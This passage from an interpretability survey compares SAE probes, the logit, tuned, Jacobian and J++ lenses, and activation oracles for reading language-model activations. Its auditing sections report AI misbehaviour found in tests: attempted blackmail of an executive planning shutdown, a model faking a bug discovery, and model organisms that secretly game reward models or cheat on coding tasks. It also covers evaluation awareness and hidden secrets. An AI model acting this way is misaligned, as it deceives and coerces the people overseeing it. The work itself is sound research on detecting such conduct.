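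### Tests against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with logistic regression on raw activations. They used 113 classification datasets and four difficult conditions: few labels, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Averaged over the datasets, logistic regression did better in all four conditions.

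SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary probes brought no consistent gain when Kantamneni and colleagues picked or combined methods for each dataset. They also used SAE features to find misleading cues and badly labelled data, but got similar results with simple methods that did not use an SAE.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts that contained jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals. They tested the probes on familiar jailbreaks and, for the out-of-distribution test, on jailbreaks missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features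 did well on familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse on new ones, and fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

One objection is that these probes tested whether a classifier built from a few concepts generalises well, which might be false even with a perfect dictionary. But the researchers also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ in place of the activation h. This probe wasn't limited to a few features, and it still did worse on new jailbreaks than a probe on h. The SAE had discarded something that mattered for the task. (The team gave SAEs a lower priority afterwards.)

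*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), tests whether a method can find the variables a model uses, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The experimenters use the method to select part of the activation, then replace that part with its value from another prompt. If the method has found the variable, the output should change as if only that variable had changed. SAE features were no better at this than the activation's raw entries. The best method learned directions from labelled examples.

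The main evidence for SAE probes comes from Tillman and Mossing, who found that probes on SAE features pooled across tokens beat ordinary last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong factual answers. The pooled probes did not do better on the sentiment of film reviews, probably because the last token carries most of the signal there and the other tokens add noise. For harassment, ten features were nearly enough when there was plenty of training data.

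This advantage may come as much from reading the whole text as from the SAE. Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum or mean of raw activations did worse than using the last token alone, but they did not try an attention probe. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that pooled SAE features did well until they compared them with simple probes that read many tokens. In two of four comparisons, Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar data than last-token probes that had matched them on familiar data.

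An SAE is a poor first replacement for a failed linear probe if the investigator has labels. SAEs are more useful without labels, because the active features may include a property that nobody thought to label. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* does not rule out that a future kind of SAE will do better.

### Gaps in the dictionary

The loss function explains how an SAE can miss a property that a linear probe reads easily. Suppose a property moves the activation by an amount δ along a direction that nothing else uses, and the SAE has a feature for that direction. The best strength f for the feature minimises

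(δ − f)² + λf

The resulting strength is f = δ − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a property with δ = 2 gets a strength of 1.5, and a property with δ = 0.4 gets zero. A linear probe could still read the second property almost perfectly if other variation along that direction were small, say 0.1. The SAE drops this property because it contributes little to the size of the activation, regardless of how reliable or important the property is. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features, so it can also drop a faint property.

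A property can also have a feature that often fails to activate when the property is present. In feature absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that word already encodes its first letter. People check the passages that activate the broad feature most strongly, where it looks correct, so they don't notice the misses. An investigator who finds a feature that seems to represent deception should therefore measure its recall on known deceptive texts before treating its inactivity as evidence that a text isn't deceptive.

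### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens has no dictionary to learn, because it uses the model's own vocabulary. After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same step to an activation from an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words for any layer. The method often works in later layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream. It fails in earlier layers, where the model may represent the same concept along a different direction.

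The tuned lens, from 2023, tries to correct for this by replacing h with Ah + b. Researchers train a separate matrix A and constant b for each layer so that the lens matches the model's final prediction. Because of this training, the lens predicts the answer well but is bad at showing how the model gets there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on a question that the model answers with "red" after identifying Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower.

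In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix left the activation almost unchanged. Its better predictions came from the constant b, which is the same for every input and so does not depend on the activation.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It also uses one matrix per layer, but they calculate the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it to predict the output.

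A small change to one entry of an activation changes the model's later activations slightly. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j gives how fast entry i of a final-layer activation changes as entry j of the earlier activation changes. The lens uses the average

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

over the positions t in a text, over t′ for the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The readout is then

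lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J h))

Averaging over many texts separates a concept from its use in one context. In a question about legs, the representation of a spider pushes the model towards "8", and in a question about food it might push towards "flies". These context-specific effects tend to cancel in the average, leaving the representation's usual effect, which is to make the model more likely to write "spider", now or later. The lens therefore lists words that the model is disposed to write, even if they are not about to appear in its output.

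When J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last layers and differ increasingly in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model should compute before answering. The Jacobian lens ranked that concept highest on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. Ten texts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses. But it is the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, so how well a lens predicts the output is a poor guide to how well it reveals intermediate steps.

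### Swapping one concept for another

A readout can make sense to a person and still have nothing to do with the model's answer. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, changing nothing else, and the answer went from 8 to 6.

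Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer itself, so the model was using the concept before it had the answer. The swaps therefore did more than replace one answer with another, which could have happened if the direction for "spider" contained a little of the answer "8".

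Many different computations can use the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 worked at double strength. Nearly all the successes at normal strength came from a few categories. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, while number-word swaps never worked. The model may handle small numbers differently, or represent them along directions that don't match the words.

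In one experiment on linear probes, researchers built a difference-of-means probe for each unspoken concept and split its direction into a sum of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The sum typically explained 10–15% of the probe direction's variance. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, or 6% when the researchers also held the concept's lens components fixed. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little effect on the answer, which may help to explain why a direction can be good for detecting a property but poor for changing behaviour.

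The model doesn't use these directions for everything. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model was answering a question about a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But with the same replacement, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires tracking their length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the prompt asked for the length. So a concept missing from the readout may still be in the activations, and the model may still be using it.

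### Auditing with the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". The last two words suggested that the model had recognised the situation as artificial.

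They then removed the directions for 28 words related to testing and fiction. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 without the intervention. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model had behaved well, but not the only one, since it still refused in 93% of runs and often gave ethical reasons.

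The lens also produced revealing words in real audits. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" and then "fake" before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

Examples like these are easy to over-interpret. The lens gives a list of words for every token at every layer, so someone who already knows the outcome has many chances to find a word that fits. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens is finding something significant, but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations. A better test is to choose the words in advance and compare the model with a normal one.

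Gurnee and colleagues did this with two model organisms. The first had learned to cater to the biases of the reward models used in training and to hide that it was doing so. When the researchers applied the Jacobian lens at the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared regularly, even for ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The lens showed neither word in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the model that had the objective.

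The second organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared often at the start of its replies and almost never at the start of the normal model's. However, much of this signal was present after the model trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The words may partly show that the model associates coding with cheating, which would make them weaker evidence that it intends to cheat in the reply it is about to write.

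An automated auditor can also use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave a language model access to the readouts and had it judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six transcripts. With the lens, the auditor did modestly better than with SAE features on four of the claims and worse on one. It roughly matched an auditor using a natural language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts, even though the correct answers came from that method's earlier findings. The lens was inadequate when a claim was too specific for a list of words to establish. For example, "reward" and "rejected" were too vague to show whether Opus had represented the fact that it had met a hidden goal.

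### Single words and unreadable layers

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The output is also an unordered list, so it may show that the model is representing a threat and an executive, but not who is threatening whom.

To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The direction for word w is

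(Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average activation at the end of those passages, μ is the average over all words, Σ describes how the activations vary and λ is a small constant. This is a difference-of-means probe with a correction for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. It read four-token words about as well as single-token ones, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as words grew longer. It sometimes shares the tuned lens's habit of showing the answer too early.

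The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Those layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read what they hold. Even in the layers where the lens works, the best-fitting combination of its directions explains at most 10% of an activation's variance. The lens may also perform poorly on small models, since in an independent test on GPT-2, a model from 2019, it did worse than the logit lens even at finding intermediate steps.

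SAEs and lenses can help interpret each other. One SAE feature in Claude fired most strongly on technical passages, which would suggest the label "scientific writing". Applied to the feature's decoder direction, the Jacobian lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages turned out to include hoax papers. When the feature was suppressed in the blackmail test, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) extends the logit lens to interpret SAE features. It reads both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs the feature promotes, including effects that pass through later parts of the model.

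### The J++ lens and what linear maps can read

Some positions in a text give very noisy derivatives, and the Jacobian lens counts every position equally. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in *Circuits Updates* (2026), presented the J++ lens, which groups the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines them with learned weights a:

J⁺⁺ = a₁J₁ + a₂J₂ + …

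In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The method also calculates derivatives differently to reduce errors in early layers, and filters out words that keep appearing for no good reason. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the method finds unspoken intermediate concepts more reliably than the Jacobian lens, but describe the work as preliminary.

The lens is linear despite the clusters. Its weights are fixed before anyone uses it, so every activation at a layer passes through the same matrix.

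| Lens | Applied to h before the vocabulary step | Where the map comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | No fitting | Hard to read in early layers |
| Tuned | Ah + b | Training to match the final prediction | Hides intermediate steps behind the answer |
| Jacobian | Jh | Average derivatives over 1,000 texts | Noisy in early layers; single tokens only |
| J++ | J⁺⁺h | Weighted average of derivatives from clusters | Single tokens only; little testing so far |

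In all four lenses, a word's score is essentially a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The rescaling step multiplies all of an activation's scores by about the same factor, so it barely affects their order. For the Jacobian lens, the weights for a word are the matching row of UJ, so each row is in effect a linear probe that required no labelled examples.

On the model with the hidden objective, the Jacobian lens found "reward" and "bias" in the same activations where the logit lens missed them. Both lenses are linear, so the difference came from the directions they used. A failed linear probe is therefore not enough reason to switch to a non-linear one.

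SAE features are nearly linear too. Before the ReLU, each feature is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so a linear classifier that uses those sums for a single token can compute only what an ordinary linear probe can. Tillman and Mossing tried such a classifier on film reviews, and it did about as well as the ordinary probe.

When a probe fails, an investigator can use a lens direction to check its result. Gurnee and colleagues built a score to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 represents a situation as a test. The score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. When the researchers rewrote 11 sets of test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all of them. It is still a crude detector, since a conversation about novels could raise it, and six of 16 evaluations scored no higher than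 ordinary conversations with Claude.

If a score like this separates the classes where a trained probe failed, the activations contain a usable linear signal, and the investigator should look for the problem in the probe's training data. If the score also fails, the activations may still encode the property. There may be no single word for it, or the model may use it without being likely to mention it.

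## Activation oracles

A lens gives single words without showing how they relate. An activation oracle (AO) is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in sentences, so it could in principle describe those relations. It also lets the investigator write a question instead of collecting labels and training a new probe for every property. In a summary of the method, Anthropic says it hopes oracles will serve as probes "on demand". The main difficulty is establishing that an answer came from the model's internal state and not from the surrounding text or the oracle's own knowledge.

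### Patching an activation into another prompt

Activation oracles grew out of a technique that needs no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an activation from a model as it reads one text and inserts it into another run of the model, on a prompt with a placeholder, such as the X in "Tell me facts about X". The researchers replace the placeholder's activation with the inserted one at a chosen layer, then let the model continue. Nothing else from the original text reaches the new run, so any description of X must come from the inserted activation or from what the model already knows.

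The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight into the final layer. Inserting it at an earlier layer lets the remaining layers turn it into a phrase or sentence. Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers and got descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. Without any training examples, the method also did significantly better than trained probes on six of twelve tasks that involved reading facts and everyday attributes, and about equally well on five others.

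Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information. Suppose someone inserts the activation for "France" in place of X in "The capital of X is" and the model writes "Paris". The activation may have contained only the country, and the later layers may have supplied the capital.

SelfIE, another method from 2024, also inserts an activation into a prompt that asks for an interpretation. Both methods put an activation where it would not normally occur, so the results can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) addressed this by training a model to interpret activations.

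Pan and colleagues had a commercial language model write instructions for an assistant, along with questions and answers about how the assistant would behave. For example, an instruction might tell the assistant to talk like a pirate, and a question might ask about its tone. They ran the target model on a conversation under each instruction, inserted its activations into a second copy of the model, and trained that copy to answer the questions correctly. The dataset had 16,732 items. Some items left out the activations for the instruction, so the second copy had to infer the instruction from the activations for later tokens.

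Barez and colleagues point out that a reader trained this way on too little or too narrow data may memorise superficial links between activations and answers. Researchers therefore made the training data much larger and more varied.

### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a general reader that could answer questions unlike any in its training. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and leaves the original weights alone. Reading an activation takes four steps:

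1. Run the target model on a text and collect the activations v₁ to v_K for K of its tokens at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, K placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Layer 18: ??? Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder.
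4. Let the oracle finish its computation and write an answer.

The addition follows the formula

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

where |v| is the length of v. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by |h| gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation. If h has length 10 and v has length 400, the oracle adds a vector of length 10 that points the same way as v. This puts activations from different layers on the same scale, but it also hides the original length from the oracle, which a linear probe could have used. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h with v, as in LatentQA, but activations at the placeholders then grew 100,000-fold during training.

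They trained the oracle on three tasks, with about a million examples in all:

| Task | Examples | Source of the activations | What the oracle must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Web pages and conversations | The tokens just before or after |
| Classification | 336,000 | Texts from seven labelled datasets | Yes or no to a question about, for example, sentiment or truth |
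| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Conversations from the LatentQA dataset | A description of how the assistant behaves |

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can make as much data for it as they like. The tokens to predict never overlap with the tokens whose activations the oracle receives. In the classification task, the oracle became brittle when it always read the same token position, so the researchers varied the position.

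Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B took 10 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. For Llama 3.3 70B, it took 90 hours of processor time on the newer H200. Running an oracle is more demanding. Anthropic notes that answering a single question takes more computation than producing the activation did, because the oracle has to process its prompt and then generate an answer token by token.

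### Secrets and fine-tuned facts

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, then tested them on fine-tuned versions. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The researchers sent each copy the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and collected its activations. They then asked the oracle for the secret word.

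In another test, Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow an instruction without revealing it. It received the instruction in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A third test used models fine-tuned on invented biographies of 100 people. The prompt gave only a person's name, and the oracle had to supply facts such as the person's favourite food.

In the last test, the researchers used the oracle to investigate what fine-tuning had changed. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent read the oracle's descriptions, questioned both models, and wrote a hypothesis, which another model graded from 1 to 5.

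| Test | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads internal states |
| Fine-tuned facts, open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy of the model |
| What fine-tuning changed | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for an earlier method based on activation differences |

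The oracles needed much less preparation than the methods they beat, some of which ran in several stages tuned by hand for each task. But starting the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and letting the model complete it worked better than any internal method for finding the hidden instruction.

The tie on model comparison is hard to interpret because both methods came close to the highest score possible with these models. A score of 2 meant that the auditor had found the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. Higher scores required it to notice broader problems with the model, and only one of the six models showed much broad misalignment.

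The 14% for fine-tuned facts may be due as much to a difficult test as to a weak oracle. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where guessing scores 50%. Their knowledge may have been hard to retrieve from a name alone. The oracle reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

Adding training tasks generally improved results, and ten of twelve combinations of model and test did best with all three tasks. The variety of tasks helped as well as the amount of data. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included context prediction did better on most tests than one without it.

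### Text inversion and borrowed knowledge

An oracle's answer can be correct without providing any new information about the target model. In text inversion, the oracle recovers the nearby text from the activation and answers from that, as any language model could if given the text. Context prediction trains oracles to recover this text, so text inversion is a likely explanation for a correct answer whenever the text contains it.

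*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested whether popular benchmarks can show that a reader model gets information from activations that it couldn't get from the text. The benchmarks asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A LatentQA reader with access to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and an ordinary copy of Llama that read the text both averaged 0.64. On Ministral 8B, the reader averaged 0.61 and the ordinary model 0.68.

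They then trained one model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had another model answer from the reconstruction alone. This method scored 0.82 on currencies, where the LatentQA reader scored 0.79, and 0.76 on athletes' sports, where the reader scored 0.84. The activations therefore preserve enough of the text to explain most of the reader's success. This does not prove that the reader reconstructed the text, but a benchmark that can mostly be answered from reconstructed text cannot show that the reader did anything more.

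The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found a clear case when they asked an oracle whether Qwen3 was hiding information about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it knows the same facts. Across three topics, it detected censorship in five of nine trials with activations and seven of nine without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript detected it in five. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the oracle's own censorship, and the activations provided no visible benefit.

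Running the oracle with no activations is an easy way to detect answers that come from the oracle's own knowledge rather than from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later workshop paper on the same experiments, recommends this as a standard check, along with testing on tasks where text inversion cannot help.

The secret words and invented biographies pass both checks, because the answer appears neither in the text nor in the oracle's training. Karvonen and colleagues had also shuffled the biographies so that a name gave no hint of a person's nationality or tastes. The 14% score is therefore better evidence that the oracle reads activations than a much higher score on currencies. Li and colleagues had earlier found that LatentQA readers did barely better than chance on biographies of this kind and often filled in answers from facts stored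 in their own weights.

Under the definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only when the model has information that the transcript lacks, such as a secret it learned in fine-tuning.

Neither check detects a subtler problem, which is that the oracle may draw a conclusion the model has not drawn. For example, a model may represent several clues about a user without combining them, while the oracle combines them and reports that the user is Irish. Anthropic uses this example to explain why oracles may be too expressive. A large non-linear probe has the same problem when it adds two numbers before the model does, but an oracle has billions of parameters available for such computation.

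### Tests on ordinary reasoning

Secrets fine-tuned into a model are easy to test but unusual, so Jakkli and colleagues tried the released oracles on models that nobody had trained to hide anything. Most of these experiments used Qwen3 32B as it reasoned in writing. For example, they asked the oracles what the model was uncertain about or which alternatives it was considering.

A language-model judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers vague or generic. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any mathematics problem and is hard to disprove. More specific answers were often confabulations, meaning confident statements that the activation does not support. When the model was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle described the model as arranging the letters of "BANANA". In a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned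 the number of eggs laid by two hens.

The researchers also designed three tests on which text inversion would not help. In one, Qwen had to solve sums without writing out its reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number Qwen was about to write. The oracle kept giving "10" and "12", whether the answer was 138 or −8,369, and it did no better on 1 + 1. The researchers did not check whether the right number was among the oracle's likelier answers. They also read the activations halfway through the model, where Qwen may not have finished a difficult sum, but this doesn't explain the failure on 1 + 1 well.

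Another test kept the tokens the same but changed the problem the model was reasoning about. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one that lacked a key fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They picked 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", and inserted each phrase into its reasoning about both versions. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave both versions the same verdict on whether information was missing. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and when a fact was missing, it never identified which one.

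This is strong evidence that the oracle depended on the tokens themselves. It is weaker evidence that the oracle failed to use information in the activations, because the test assumes that the missing fact can be read from the activations on a few neutral words. Training a probe on the same activations could have tested that assumption.

The sycophancy test used moral dilemmas on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed the model's answer, although its reasoning never mentioned the hint. The oracle had to distinguish replies influenced by a hint from other replies. Its AUROC was about 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a probe. But the researchers scored the probe on its own training data, so the 0.77 is not evidence that the oracle missed anything. The test was also small, with ten prompts with the hint and ten without.

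The researchers asked the oracle to explain 2,300 moments when the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its explanations were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed those that a language model could have worked out from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model backtracked for a different reason, while keeping the tokens whose activations the oracle read identical. The oracle changed its explanation correctly in eight cases, each time repeating a keyword from just before those tokens. In one of these, the model originally checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked only the last digit. The oracle's explanation shifted from algebraic identities to digits, but "units digit" appeared in the text right before those tokens. The activations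 clearly affected the explanation, but perhaps only by preserving a nearby word.

The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. Given four possible reasons for backtracking, it chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the tokens. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

The most impressive result was on steering. When the researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the model's activations, the text it wrote hardly changed, and a language model that read the text did not detect the change. The oracle, however, described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". This may help explain why oracles do so well on fine-tuned secrets. Narrow fine-tuning can work much like adding a constant direction to the activations, which would make it easier to detect than something an ordinary model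 represents only briefly. Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid this by mixing ordinary chat into most of their fine-tuning data, but may not have removed the effect entirely.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested oracles and other methods for reading internal states on models with known quirks, and found that how easily a method finds a quirk depends strongly on how the researchers trained the quirk into the model. A success rate on one set of these models is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

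### Getting more out of the same oracle

Some of the poor results came from how researchers scored the answers. In June 2026, a team that included Karvonen and Nanda replied to the criticisms in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026). They noticed that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to every yes/no question. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle was 50% accurate. But when they scored each example by how much more probable "Yes" was than "No", the AUROC was 0.83, which means the oracle ranked the examples well but its threshold for answering "Yes" was in the wrong place.

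This reply does not fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC. They do not say how they turned the oracle's answers into scores, and an AUROC calculated from yes/no answers alone would have the same bias. The two teams also used somewhat different tests, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from scoring.

Oracles also did better when given activations from more tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3 8B was about to backtrack and had a judge rate the answers out of 5. The average was 1.26 with only the last token's activation and 2.10, still a low score, with the last 50. With about 20 tokens, the oracle matched an ordinary copy of Qwen that had read the full text, and with 50 it did better. It also confabulated less as it received more activations. An oracle limited to one token can fail for the same reason as a last-token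 probe.

Free-form answers have no single "Yes" or "No" to score, so they need a different remedy. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the unfiltered oracle would get 466 right and 534 wrong, while the filtered one would answer 194 and get about 183 right and 11 wrong. Filtering therefore suits an auditor who needs a few reliable leads much better than a monitor that has to judge every case.

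Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied this more systematically, with 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. They compared free answers with forced choice, which picks the word that the oracle gives the highest probability among the 20 possible secret words. The AUROCs in the last two columns measure how well the oracle's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

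| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC of forced-choice probability | AUROC of the confidence the oracle writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.940 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.936 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.922 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.959 | 0.531 |

Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles often wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right word. In a third to a half of those cases, the oracles picked the right word under forced choice. They had therefore extracted more information from the activations than their written answers showed.

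The oracles' ratings of their own confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, were useless for judging whether an answer was right. Gemma 2's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6's gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. Agreement between 20 sampled answers worked much better, with AUROCs from 0.724 to 0.887 at the standard sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much the samples vary). With five labelled secret words, the researchers could tune the temperature so that the agreement rate roughly matched the chance of being right.

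Forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which is easy to write for some questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. It compares the scores for the two words and averages over both orders of the question, in case the oracle is biased towards the last option. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list and usually no labelled examples. For this case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend checking whether the oracle's samples agree. This check can't expose an error that the oracle makes consistently, such as answering "10" for every sum.

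The choice of layer matters as much as it does for a linear probe. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3.6 27B was 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through the model and 6% accurate with activations from halfway. On Karvonen and colleagues' secret-keeping tests, activations from halfway had worked better. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which describes a reader for activations from several models, reports a mild advantage for middle-to-late layers in Qwen3 4B. An investigator who gets nothing from an oracle should try other layers, ideally on a secret with a known answer.

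### Training a better oracle

Bauer and colleagues also changed how they trained the oracle. They suspected that LatentQA encouraged vague answers because its questions concern details of an instruction that the activations may not contain, so the oracle can only guess or stay general. In their replacement, a language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text.

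AObench measures progress with eleven tests, including ones on secret words, sycophancy, backtracking and hidden numbers. One test gives the oracle activations for the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. This makes text inversion less useful. The overall score is adjusted for chance, so guessing scores about 0.

The original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing LatentQA raised this to 0.310, the largest gain from any one change. The researchers then supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once, used the model's own reasoning instead of web pages for context prediction, and doubled the strength of the injected activations. The full recipe scored 0.435.

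The new questions at first led to more confabulation, because specific claims are easier to get wrong. Later changes raised the score for avoiding confabulation from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues describe the new oracle as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use. They caution that the language models judging open answers are noisy and that the new oracle still confabulates often.

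Oracles trained on narrow tasks for which linear probes were also available consistently matched the probes but never clearly beat them. This limits what an investigator can expect from an oracle after a linear probe has failed. The result suggests that a language model's extra capacity brings little benefit on a task with plenty of labels, though a better training method might change that.

The other finding comes from a single comparison early in the project. The researchers trained a second model on the same tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They do not consider this strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would have no advantage over a text monitor for monitoring a model as it works. It could still show what a particular activation contains or what a model had learned from fine-tuning.

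Using reinforcement learning to reward better answers improved some scores and lowered others, mainly because the judges couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Bauer and colleagues expect larger gains from better unsupervised training, especially from starting an oracle as a natural language autoencoder.

### Oracles that stop naming a secret

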